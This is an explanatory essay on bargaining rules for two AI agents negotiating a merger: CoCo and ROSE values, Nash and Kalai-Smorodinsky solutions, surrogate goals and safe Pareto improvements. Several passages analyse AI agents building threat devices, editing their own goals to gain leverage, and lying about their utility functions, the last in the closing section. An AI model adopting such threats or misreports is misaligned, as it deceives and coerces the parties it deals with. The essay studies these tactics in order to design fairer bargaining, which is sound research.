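The game of Chicken shows that an extra option can reasonably leave a player worse off. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can go straight or swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which, if only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if they crash, each gets −9. Suppose A's car has no steering wheel, through no fault of A's. Any sensible opponent swerves, and A gets 5. If A's car has a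 wheel, the opponent can ask A to swerve some of the time, and a fair arrangement gives each driver 3.

The CoCo value gives A 3 whether or not A can swerve. When A can't swerve, B can still threaten to crash. Compared with B swerving, a crash would leave A worse off by 14 and B by only 10, and the rule counts the difference in B's favor. Adding the option to swerve doesn't lower A's payoff, but only because B's threat had already lowered it.

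### Counting only what each side would do for its own sake

Diffractor's first repair changes the fallback. In Nash's threat game, each side chooses its plan for failed talks to get a better bargain. Diffractor would instead require the two plans to form a Nash equilibrium, so that each side would still want to follow its plan if the talks really had failed, given what the other side was doing. The parties then maximize their total and split the gain over this fallback evenly.

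This rule excludes many threats. In the earlier example where both sides could make threats, B's no longer counts, because carrying it out would hurt B too. A's threat is a borderline case, because carrying it out would leave A no better or worse off, so an equilibrium allows A to do it or not. If carrying it out hurt A even slightly, that threat would be excluded too, and the split would be even again.

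Diffractor prefers a broader kind of fallback, a correlated equilibrium. In it, a shared source of randomness recommends an action to each player, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation. A traffic light does this for two drivers in Chicken. Agents that can carry out a joint plan when they agree could probably also follow one when they disagree. A random mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, which isn't generally true of Nash equilibria, and correlated equilibria are much easier to compute.

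But a game can have many equilibria. In Chicken, one possible light always sends A straight, giving A 5 and B 1. Another always sends B straight, giving A 1 and B 5. Both are correlated equilibria with the highest possible total, 6, so neither leaves any gain to split. Choosing between them as the fallback therefore decides the outcome, and the drivers still have to bargain over that choice.

One commenter suggested that the parties could bargain over the fallback as well, and then over the fallback for that bargain, until so little was at stake that one of them would let the other choose. This works only if each round narrows the options, and nobody has shown that it does. A further problem with three or more parties is that what a group could get on its own depends on whether the outsiders would unite against it or fight among themselves.

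### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It's easiest to explain when the parties can pay each other.

Suppose first that only Bob can act, and Alice can only pay him. Bob's favorite action is worth $41 to him. Alice asks him to take whichever action makes their total largest instead, and promises to pay him enough that he ends up with $41 and a cent. She keeps the rest. Diffractor proved that, ignoring the cent, this is the only rule for such cases that meets five conditions:

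1. The outcome is efficient.
2. Nobody gets less than they could guarantee on their own.
3. Duplicate options make no difference.
4. Bob never loses by having more options.
5. A weapon that Bob has no wish to use for its own sake makes no difference.

When both parties can act, the rule imagines a coin toss to decide who goes first. The party that goes first chooses an action, expecting the other to reply in whatever way suits itself best. It then pays the other just enough to give the reply that maximizes their total. The other party foresees this and makes a counteroffer. It proposes the plan that is best for the two of them overall, promises the first mover exactly what it could have extracted, and keeps the remainder. A party's ROSE value is its average over the two orders. If M is the largest possible total, and S_A and S_B are the most that A and B could extract by going first, then

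A's ROSE value = (M + S_A − S_B) / 2

The Kalais' example of two hot-dog vendors shows how this differs from the CoCo value. The vendors make $300 and $100 if both go to the beach, $600 and $80 if only the second goes to the airport, and $240 and $200 if only the first does.

Suppose the first vendor moves first and takes the beach. Without a payment, the second would come too and make $100, so the first pays it $20 to go to the airport. They end up with $580 and $100. Now suppose the second vendor moves first and takes the beach. Without a payment, the first would come too and make $300. The second could pay it $60 to go to the airport and keep $140. The first therefore proposes swapping places and guarantees the second its $140, which leaves $540 for itself. Averaged over the two orders, the vendors get $560 and $120, compared with CoCo values of $440 and $240.

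The second vendor gains only $20 by competing for the beach instead of going to the airport, but this costs the first vendor $300. The CoCo value increases the second vendor's payoff because of that damage, and the ROSE value increases it much less.

Diffractor proved that the simplest kind of weapon doesn't change anyone's ROSE value. In the proof, every party has buttons that destroy other parties' utility, up to any fixed limits. A party can press its buttons without losing any utility itself, and can combine them with any other action. A can extract from B the difference between the largest total they could get together and what B would get by doing what is best for itself. A button that costs B $1,000 whatever B does lowers both figures by $1,000, so the difference stays the same.

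The next table shows what B would pay A not to use an option that hurts B, if the two had no other dealings.

| Worth of the option to A | Cost to B | CoCo value | Even split from an equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$1 | $100 | $49.50 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 | $100 | $50.50 | $50.50 | $1 |
| $10 | $100 | $55 | $55 | $10 |
| $10 | $1,000 | $505 | $505 | $10 |

ROSE compensates A for what it gives up, regardless of how much B would lose. The equilibrium fallback does as well as ROSE when A would rather not use the option, but it gives the same result as CoCo as soon as A has the slightest reason to use it, so an AI that could edit its own goals would gain about $50 by acquiring a mild taste for hurting B. A commenter raised a version of this objection but admitted that such schemes don't ensure honesty about preferences anyway. Diffractor ruled out such jumps by requiring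 that a small change in preferences never cause a large change in the result.

### ROSE for paperclips and thumbtacks

A and B have no money, so Diffractor's rule uses the weights at each point on the frontier as a local exchange rate. Call the most that a party could get without pushing the other below its fallback that party's best. At a ROSE solution,

A's weight × (A's best − A's utility) = B's weight × (B's best − B's utility)

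Nash's rule equalizes the two sides' weighted gains over the fallback, while ROSE equalizes their weighted shortfalls from the best outcome each could get. In ROSE, the fallback matters only because it limits what the other side can ask for.

In the earlier example, both fallbacks were 0.3 until A acquired a device that could lower B's. On the quarter-circle frontier, the rules give these shares to paperclips:

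| What A's device would do if talks failed | B's fallback | Nash solution | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 50% | 50% |
| Destroy half of what B values | 0.15 | 56% | 54% |
| Stop all thumbtack production | 0 | 62% | 55% |
| Also destroy thumbtacks that already exist | −1 | 84% | 55% |
| Do something ten times worse than that | −10 | 99.5% | 55% |

A still gains a little, because B can no longer reject a proposal that would leave it with less than 0.3. But once B would accept any division, A gains nothing more by making the device worse.

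ROSE still takes strength into account. If the fallback is a war that destroys nothing and that A would win with probability 0.6, ROSE gives A about 61 percent, almost the same as the Nash solution does. ROSE removes most of A's reward for being able to hurt B but keeps the reward for being able to win.

It also guarantees that both parties do better than they would by tossing a coin to decide who gets their favorite outcome, with the loser still free to walk away. The Nash solution doesn't always meet this standard.

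### Where ROSE falls short

The buttons in Diffractor's proof do the same damage however B behaves. A weapon whose damage depends on what B does can still benefit A. Suppose B can use a factory alone, which is worth $10 to B and nothing to A, or share it, which is worth $5 to B and $6 to A. If A and B can pay each other, A's ROSE value is $1 and B's is $10. If A can also rig the factory to be worthless to B unless B shares it, A's value rises to $3.50 and B's falls to $7.50.

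A harsher trap that cost B $1,000 for refusing to share would also give A $3.50. A gains in proportion to what it could make B do, and a punishment more severe than that requires gains A nothing more. Diffractor thinks that if both sides developed good enough weapons of this kind, the result would approach an even lottery over who wins outright. In the comments, Diffractor later described another candidate rule that provably avoids the problem but still needed a lot of work.

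Parties that can't pay each other may also have several ROSE solutions. The paperclip example has only one in which both weights are positive, but Diffractor draws a frontier with three. The parties will prefer different ones, so they have to bargain again. Diffractor suggests applying ROSE to this new bargain, and to any bargain that follows from it. If each round raises the minimum that both sides can count on, they will soon be arguing over tiny amounts. One reader objected that a stubborn party could still threaten to wreck everything over the last tiny amount. Diffractor replied that by then the guaranteed minimum would be close to the frontier, but hasn't proved that the process works.

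Diffractor's first extension to larger groups, which treated any two opposing coalitions as two big players, also failed on one example. The residents of a group house share it with a bomb, which counts as a player. The bomb loses $1 if it doesn't explode, and everyone else loses far more if it does. Whichever coalition includes the bomb has to compensate it, so nobody wants to include it, and the extension assigns it a value below zero. The bomb therefore explodes, because exploding guarantees it zero.

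Diffractor fixed this by putting all the players in a random order and letting each extract value from those who come later, which gives everyone at least what they could guarantee alone. But Diffractor has not proved that a ROSE solution always exists for groups whose members can't pay each other.

The most awkward case for ROSE is an ordinary sale. Bob has baked a loaf that Alice wants, and he can either give it to her or throw it away. He gains nothing by throwing it away, so under ROSE Alice owes him about a cent. A commenter asked how an honest baker could make a profit at that price, and suggested that Bob phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, she would then have to promise him $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want the bread, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she does.

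The baker example shows a problem with the whole approach. If Alice values the loaf at $5, the CoCo value gives Bob $2.50 for handing it over, and it would give him the same amount for not using a weapon that would cost her $5. In both cases, Bob's choice makes no difference to him and a $5 difference to her. A rule based only on payoffs therefore can't reward him for helping her without also rewarding him for not harming her. Separating the two cases requires some other way to decide what Alice was entitled to in the first place. In a merger, an AI that had already built a factory useful only to the other side would be in the baker's position.

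### Reducing the damage instead

Other researchers accept that threats will influence the bargain and try to make failed bargaining less harmful. Their best-known proposal is the surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative ads about his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

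B could respond similarly to A's device by changing its goals so that it minded A erasing some otherwise worthless file exactly as much as it minded losing its existing thumbtacks. If A then threatened to erase the file instead, the thumbtacks would survive failed talks, but A would still get 84 percent if the talks succeeded under Nash's rule.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AIs, considers this an advantage. Its research agenda argues that such changes can reduce the costs of conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement on what is fair. Neither side has to give up its demands to benefit. Surrogate goals therefore partly answer the worry that bargaining over a merger could be as wasteful as fighting, but they don't address the worry that power decides the weights.

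Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, define this as a change to the instructions players give their representatives that is certain to leave every player at least as well off, however the representatives would have played the original game. Players can therefore choose a safe Pareto improvement without predicting how the original game would be played, while most choices between games require such a prediction. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each, which depends on how they would play Chicken.

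In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative who can send the army to claim it or hold back. If both send armies, they go to war and each country gets a payoff of −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1.

The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and either claim the desert by sending only a leader or make no claim. They also tell the representatives to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the representatives should make a claim in exactly the cases where they would have invaded. But when both make a claim, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.

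If the representatives would have played the game's symmetric equilibrium, each invading with probability 1/4, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. When only one side makes a claim, the same side wins as before. The argument assumes that representatives avoid actions that are worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It also requires each country's instruction to apply only if the other country gives the matching one.

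Later work makes these arrangements possible in more games. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the players commit to what they will really do after each result of a symbolic version of the game, then play that version. Their later paper adds payments, including payments to outsiders. In Chicken, the drivers could agree never to crash. Whenever both chose "straight" in the symbolic game, they would take a safe outcome worth 6 in total and pay 24 to an outside investor, leaving each with −9, the same as in a crash. The investor buys this promise in advance, paying up to two thirds of a unit if it expects such a result one time in 36. Splitting that payment gives each driver a third of a unit more than in the original game, so the arrangement preserves whatever advantage either had.

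The Center's agenda applies the idea to two agents negotiating over the values of their successor. A demands that its values make up half of the successor's. B demands 80 percent for its own and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They could keep these demands but agree that, if the demands clash, both will try to take over without using the device. They could also agree to simulate the war and honor the result. Either option is better for both agents than doomsday, but their demands are still incompatible.

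Removing the worst outcome may also make the parties bolder. The Center compares this to moral hazard, where insurance makes people take more risks. A has good reason to join only if B's demand doesn't rise as a result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate after their default strategies clash. By the Center's account, it proves that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each agent will prefer an arrangement in which every agent does at least as well as if it had conceded everything the other demanded. In the example, A would do at least as well as with 20 percent of the successor's values, and B at least as well as with 50 percent. The Center lists several of those assumptions as open problems, including that the agents commit independently of each other.

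The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, so they still have to bargain, although they have much less to lose if bargaining fails. If one version of the desert agreement gave the land to the first country whenever both claimed it, that country would prefer that version. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that this difficulty "cannot be denied", but point out that a country could accept whichever improvement the other side wanted and still do better than war. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated random games to study the choice as a bargaining problem, they found that allowing payments tended to make it harder, because the players could then fight over the gains.

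Getting real systems to treat a surrogate threat exactly like the original is also hard. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested four methods on language models in 101 scenarios. Telling a model about the surrogate goal worked much worse than training it on examples or splitting the task into three steps. In the three-step method, the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and responds to the translation in a fresh context. The fresh context matters because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less willing to give in, and Alice would then go back to threatening the ads. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on other behavior.

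### Whether threats should count

Some readers think the CoCo value doesn't need the fix Diffractor is looking for. One reply on the Alignment Forum argues that the value looks ugly for two reasons, neither of which counts against it. The first is that people feel empathy, but empathy is part of their utility functions, and including it makes the results less ugly. The second is that people have moral rules, which reflect bargains society has already reached. Imagining a world of open threats feels like abandoning those bargains, which nobody wants to do, but this doesn't show that the CoCo value is wrong for agents who have no bargains yet.

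This explanation of the disgust is reasonable, and it suggests that A and B, who care only about paperclips and thumbtacks, have no reason to be disgusted. But Diffractor's main complaint is that the CoCo value rewards building more harmful weapons before the talks, and agents without empathy can regret that waste too.

A commenter under *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* disputed Diffractor's test of a threat, which is whether the person making it would still want to carry it out after talks had failed. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should instead choose the policy that works best overall, judged in advance, and stick to it even when one of its steps turns out to harm the agent. A driver who follows such a theory might rightly go straight if bargaining breaks down, because that policy makes the other driver swerve. On this view, the threat to crash is credible,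 and a rule that ignores it relies on a disputed position about rational commitment.

Diffractor ran into the same difficulty. Suppose both drivers are resolved never to give in to threats. Each intends to go straight and regards the other's refusal to swerve as a threat, so each ignores it and they crash. To say which driver is making the threat, one has to decide whose plan came first. ROSE settles this with an imaginary coin toss, which treats the drivers equally but doesn't show that either was wrong to think its own plan came first.

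Even where the order is clear, people disagree about what counts as a threat. One commenter thought it reasonable that somebody who gives up an action worth $10 should receive $10. The commenter also imagined a thief who could steal a homeowner's gold but would suffer if the homeowner defended it. A thief who followed a rule of ignoring every threat would also ignore the homeowner's defense.

Another commenter thought that people should ideally choose their axioms before they have a motive to drop one. A and B already have such motives. If A has the device that could destroy existing thumbtacks, A gets 84 percent under Nash's rule and 55 percent under ROSE, so A will defend the axiom that B wants to give up.

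## Agreeing on a rule when each side gains from a different one

A bargaining solution settles the weights only if A and B apply the same one. Nash's rule and ROSE give different answers about A's device, and economists have defended several other rules, each based on a reasonable principle. A and B will each tend to favor the principle that benefits them most.

Suppose the device would stop all thumbtack production if the talks failed, so A's fallback is 0.3 and B's is 0. With these fallbacks, Nash's rule puts 62 percent of the resources into paperclips, ROSE puts in 55 percent, and two other well-known rules put in 59 and 71 percent.

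### The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published their rule in 1975. Like ROSE, it starts from each party's best. The solution is the point on the Pareto frontier where both make the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(A's utility − A's fallback) / (A's best − A's fallback) = (B's utility − B's fallback) / (B's best − B's fallback)

In the example, A can get a utility of at most 1. B can get at most about 0.95, because A would refuse any deal worth less than 0.3 to it, and reaching 0.3 takes 9 percent of the resources. If 59 percent of the resources go to paperclips, each party gets 67 percent of its largest possible gain.

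The egalitarian solution, which Kalai proposed in 1977, makes the gains themselves equal. At 71 percent paperclips, A and B both gain 0.54.

| Rule | Share spent on paperclips | A's utility | B's utility | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 59% | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Nash | 62% | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Egalitarian | 71% | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Gains can be called equal only on a common scale, so the egalitarian solution brings back the dispute over units. It also reverses the incentive, because B benefits from doubling its utility numbers under a weighted sum but loses by doing so under the egalitarian solution. Doubling them makes B's gain look twice as large, which raises A's share from 71 to 90 percent. B would do better to halve its original numbers, which would cut A's share from 71 to 45 percent.

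*Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) suggests a common scale for two agents choosing a joint policy. It scores a proposal for each agent by the chance that a random default would leave that agent worse off than the proposal would. If every paperclip share were equally likely to be the default, a 59 percent share would beat the default 59 percent of the time for A and 41 percent of the time for B, so only an even split would give both the same score. The scale is objective once the default is in place, but A would have to accept a random default instead of the fallback its device gives it.

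The other two rules need no common scale, but they differ over whether options that nobody chooses should affect the outcome. Suppose a fifth of the resources turned out to be useless for paperclips. No rule in the table gave A more than 80 percent, so the Nash and egalitarian solutions don't change. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution falls from 59 to 53 percent, because it depends on the most A could get, which is now lower. Someone who likes Nash's fourth condition will find this arbitrary. But Kalai and Smorodinsky thought that if A's options improve at every level of utility B might demand, A shouldn't end up with less, and Nash's rule can violate this.

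When the parties' situations are symmetric, all these rules recommend an even split, so the choice between them doesn't matter. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) uses the term "normative disagreement" for asymmetric cases in which agents follow different but defensible principles for choosing among efficient outcomes. A and B are in this position as soon as one has a better fallback than the other.

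### Bargaining over the rule

If A and B bargained over which rule to use, they would need a second rule to settle the bargaining, and they would probably disagree about that one too.

This regress may be harmless if each round leaves less to argue about. Diffractor hoped this was true for games with several ROSE solutions but had no proof, and later learned that Harsanyi had suggested much the same remedy decades earlier. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) gives a formal result for two parties who propose different solutions. Its procedure improves the disagreement point at every stage and converges to a point on the Pareto frontier.

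In the example, suppose A insists on the egalitarian solution and B on Kalai-Smorodinsky. Even B's rule gives A 59 percent of the resources, and even A's rule gives B 29 percent, so they can guarantee each other those amounts, which leaves 12 percent in dispute. They then apply both rules again, with the guaranteed amounts as the new fallbacks. A's rule now gives A 65.9 percent, and B's rule gives A 65.0 percent. After one more round the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point, and they settle near 65.5 percent for A.

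They could also toss a coin between the two rules. That gives A an expected utility of 0.805 and B 0.590, which is only slightly worse for each than a guaranteed 65 percent. So disagreeing about rules need not waste much utility, provided both parties hold their views sincerely.

If the two sides don't have to keep the same rule in every round, each can gain by exaggerating its opening demand. Suppose A opens by demanding 80 percent, under a rule invented for the purpose, and returns to the egalitarian solution in later rounds. A then ends up with about 71 percent instead of 65.5 percent. B can do the same, and if both open by demanding everything, the first round guarantees neither side anything.

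In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), the economist Eric van Damme studied a game in which the parties choose their rules strategically. Each player names a bargaining solution and demands what it would give them. If the demands are incompatible, the players discard every outcome that gives either of them more than they demanded. They then apply their solutions to the smaller set that remains, and so on.

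This favors Nash's rule. Suppose A names Nash and B names Kalai-Smorodinsky. A demands the utility it gets from 62 percent, and B demands the utility it gets when A has 59 percent. Outcomes that give either party more than it demanded are then discarded. This doesn't change A's next demand, because Nash's rule is unaffected by the removal of outcomes it wouldn't have chosen. It does change B's, because B's rule depends on the most each party could get, and the cut lowers B's maximum by more than A's. B's rule gives A 60.5 percent in the second round and 61.2 percent in the third, and A's share keeps rising toward the 62 percent it has demanded from the start.

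Van Damme allowed only rules that are efficient, scale-invariant and symmetric, and under which a party doesn't suffer when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Among these, only Nash's rule is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* also shows that a much weaker condition can replace Nash's independence axiom. Trockel (2002) later extended the approach to any number of players and let them name any bargaining solution.

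These results depend on the procedure for reconciling the demands, so they do not clearly escape the regress. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out that van Damme's procedure can lead to inefficient outcomes and repaired it without changing the conclusion. Youngsub Chun's modification did change the conclusion. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), it makes only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution optimal in van Damme's sense. Chun's version was also inefficient, and the 2003 paper fixes this while still selecting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012), a different procedure leads back to Nash's rule when the agents start from two opposed ideas of equality.

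A would therefore propose van Damme's procedure and B would propose Chun's. They now disagree about how to choose a rule instead of which rule to use, but the dispute is smaller, because the two procedures differ by 3 percent of the resources and their original rules differed by 12 percent. Part of that reduction comes from van Damme's entry conditions, which A has no obvious reason to accept. These conditions exclude the egalitarian solution because it isn't scale-invariant.

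A rule might instead win for practical reasons. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which outcomes a society can most easily sustain when its members can break the norm at a cost. Depending on the assumptions about technology, the answer is the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money or something else. This could explain why a population of AIs that often merged would settle on a convention, but two AIs that meet for the first time, with nobody else around, have no such convention.

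### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a policy for agents that disagree about what is fair and won't change their minds. An agent following it may accept less than it thinks is fair, but it makes sure the other side never profits from asking for more.

In one version, the agent lists the outcomes it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both sides. If the fair outcome is worth 100 to each, the next might be worth 98 to the agent and 99 to the other side, and the one after that 96 and 98. The other side makes a similar list from its own idea of fairness, and they look for an outcome on both lists. If their ideas of fairness are too far apart, they make no deal.

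For A and B, the lists meet just below the point where each side gets what the other considers fair for it. About 59 percent of the resources goes to paperclips, 29 percent goes to thumbtacks, and the remaining 12 percent is wasted. Both sides are still far better off than with no merger, which would give A a utility of 0.3 and B a utility of zero.

The other version uses probabilities and is easiest to see in the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair but is offered only $4, which would leave $6 for the proposer. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so that the proposer gets slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, where a fair offer would have given them the full $5.

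| Offer | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Responder's average | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $2 | 63% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $1 | 56% | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The fair offer is the only one in the table that the responder always accepts. A responder who refused everything below $5 would also give the proposer a reason to be fair, but would get nothing from a proposer who sincerely believed that $4 was right. Another policy is to accept each offer with a probability equal to the fraction of the money offered. The proposer still does best by offering $5, but the responder accepts $4 only 40 percent of the time. Under Yudkowsky's policy, the responder accepts unfair offers as often as possible without making them more profitable for the proposer than a fair one.

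If B applied this policy to A's demand for 71 percent, it would agree with a probability of just under 87 percent. A's average utility would then be 0.77, the same as under B's own rule, and B's would be 0.47. The version with lists also gives A about 0.77 but gives B 0.54, so B does better by agreeing to a merger that throws away 12 percent of the resources than by running a 13 percent risk of no merger. But the parties would need some way to throw the resources away for good. Once they have a deal that wastes 12 percent, both would gain by dividing that 12 percent instead, and if they expect to divide it, they have a reason to exaggerate again.

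The waste therefore serves a purpose, and its size depends on how far apart the parties' ideas of fairness are. If A and B each thought that 90 percent was their own fair share, the lists would meet where each gets 10 percent and 80 percent is wasted. One critic of the policy similarly argued that it wastes little in the ultimatum game, where most people's ideas of fairness are close together, but in complicated real-world bargains could waste nearly as much as never giving in. An agent could reduce the waste by revising its idea of fairness when others often refuse its offers, but others could then refuse offers just to make it revise. Yudkowsky's policy also assumes that some method of fair division exists, though he acknowledges that utilities have no natural common scale.

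A side loses more by refusing when the other side has a weapon. Suppose A's device would also destroy thumbtacks that already exist, which lowers B's fallback to −1, and A demands the 84 percent that Nash's rule would give it. If B considers an even split fair, it should agree with probability just under 66 percent. The talks then fail about one time in three and B loses its thumbtacks, so B's average utility is about −0.08, compared with 0.4 if it always gave in. The policy is worth this loss only if A foresees it and asks for less.

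### Learning agents with different rules

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when the agents learn their rules before they meet. They imagined two companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate for them and then deploy the systems without agreeing on a standard.

Their simplest game is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Tossing a coin to decide which concert both attend gives them averages of 3 and 1.5. Each of these three ways to coordinate can be defended on a reasonable principle, since Bach gives the largest total, Stravinsky gives the most to whoever gets less, and the coin toss maximizes the Nash product.

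The researchers trained some agents with an algorithm that accounts for how an agent's moves will affect the other agent's learning. They gave these agents no principle of fairness. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from different training runs cooperated when paired. In the repeated concert game, different runs had settled on different concerts, so agents often failed to coordinate with those from other runs.

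Other agents followed an explicit principle, a form of tit-for-tat in which they cooperated according to a chosen welfare function (a formula that scores outcomes for the group) and punished a partner who defected. These agents also played a game on a grid with two kinds of coins. The players could collect one kind only by moving onto it together, which gave the largest total payoff but benefited one player more. Only the player who gained less could collect the other kind. Under a welfare function that accounted for inequality, that player was supposed to take some of these coins and not be punished for it. An agent that maximized the total could mistake this for defection and punish it.

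To deal with this, the researchers built "norm-adaptive" agents that accept more than one welfare function. When such an agent detects that its partner is following another function the agent accepts, it picks its own function again at random instead of punishing the partner. It still punishes real defection. The table shows scores for each pairing in the coin game, where 1 is the best possible outcome by at least one of the two functions and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

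| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts total only | Second agent accepts equality only | Second agent accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, one mismatched pair almost completely failed to cooperate, but the pair with the functions swapped scored 0.92. The game isn't symmetric, so a likely explanation is that each agent in the first pair followed the function that favored itself, while each agent in the second followed the one that favored its partner. If so, principled disagreement is harmful mainly when each side's principle also serves its own interests, as it does for A and B.

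An agent that accepts both functions ends up following the equality function whenever its partner accepts nothing else, so a partner that insists on one function always gets it. Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off between flexibility and exploitability is unavoidable under their assumptions. When two agents with different welfare functions meet, and each one's policy is in equilibrium with partners that share its own function, neither can get more than the lower of the two payoffs it would have had under the two functions. An agent that does better than this against a range of partners must give up the equilibrium property, which makes it exploitable.

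If A is committed to the egalitarian solution and B to Kalai-Smorodinsky, this limit is 0.77 for A and 0.54 for B, which is also where Yudkowsky's lists meet. The 12 percent waste is therefore the least that two agents can lose if they hold to different rules and neither will let itself be exploited, rather than a defect of his proposal.

The experiments are a weaker guide to a merger. The agents were small, played simple games and could not discuss their principles before acting. They also knew each other's rewards exactly, which made agreement easier. A and B could talk first and might notice that they would lose 12 percent by holding to different rules, but each would still prefer the other to be flexible.

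### What people and language models choose

Most people seem to find some compromises more reasonable than others. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to advise an imaginary local health department on proposals that would affect three equally large groups. In one scenario, the first proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for the other two, while the second would cut it by $51 for everybody. The savings have a larger sum under the first proposal (203 against 153), but a larger product, called the Nash product, under the second (about 133,000 against 10,000).

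The two rules usually agree, so the researchers systematically generated scenarios where they don't. When the possible benefits were only 1, 51 or 101, the rules disagreed in 162 of 19,657 cases. With benefits drawn at random between 1 and 101, the rules disagreed about 17 percent of the time. Each way of presenting the choices, such as with or without charts, had 102 participants. Where the rules disagreed, people strongly preferred the proposal with the larger product. The language models tested, including GPT-4, often didn't share these preferences.

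For somebody designing an AI to serve several groups, this is useful evidence against simply adding up their utilities. It has less bearing on A and B, because the participants were outsiders with nothing at stake. Every group also had the same fallback, so the study didn't test whether people would give more to a group with a better alternative or a weapon. In the medical scenario, someone concerned for the worst-off group would also choose the second proposal, so that choice doesn't show whether a participant favored Nash's rule or simply liked equality.

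There is little evidence about how language models bargain over a rule. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, study a related problem, the choice of a negotiator. They use data from GLEE, a benchmark in which language models take turns making offers under dozens of market conditions. Two players, Alice and Bob, each pick one of 13 models to bargain for them, and Alice's model makes the first offer.

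If Alice and Bob each pick the best model given the other's choice, Alice uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their average payoffs are 0.047 and 0.026, for a total of 0.073. A platform that allowed only Google's Gemini models, except one older version, would raise the total by about 11 percent. One that recommended pairs of models and gave vouchers to those who followed the recommendation would raise it by about 30 percent. So the parties can lose a good part of the possible gain through their choice of models, before negotiations begin. However, these models are far weaker than those of late 2026, and average payoffs don't measure which outcomes the models treated as fair.

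An invented example in the same paper is closer to the choice between rules. Two companies have to choose a format for their agents' negotiations. The first prefers ordinary language and the second prefers a structured protocol. If they choose the same format, the company that prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they choose different formats, each loses 2. When both choose at random with the equilibrium probabilities, they choose different formats about half the time, and their expected combined payoff is less than 2, compared with 8 when they agree.

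A mediator can prevent this by promising a bonus of 8 to whichever company chooses ordinary language while the other doesn't. Both then choose ordinary language, so the mediator never has to pay the bonus. But the mediator could also have steered them to the structured protocol without paying anything, so its choice determines which company gets 5. Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider a mediator that picks a format by tossing a fair coin and recommends it to both, which gives each company 4 on average. A and B could build such a mediator themselves if they agreed on the two rules to choose between by coin toss.

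## Misreporting, arming and committing before the merger

Even if A and B have agreed to use Nash's rule, they still have to supply their utility functions and fallbacks. Each can manipulate these inputs before the talks begin by lying about what it wants, changing what it wants, building a weapon, or binding itself to refuse low offers. If these preparations use as many resources as a war would, the merger has only moved the conflict to an earlier date.

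### Lying about diminishing returns

Let both fallbacks be zero, and let x be A's share of the resources. With honest reports, Nash's rule maximizes √x × √(1−x) and splits the resources evenly. If A claims that its utility is x instead of √x, the rule maximizes x × √(1−x), and A gets 67 percent. A's true utility rises from 0.71 to 0.82, and B's falls from 0.71 to 0.58. If B tells the same lie, each gets 50 percent again.

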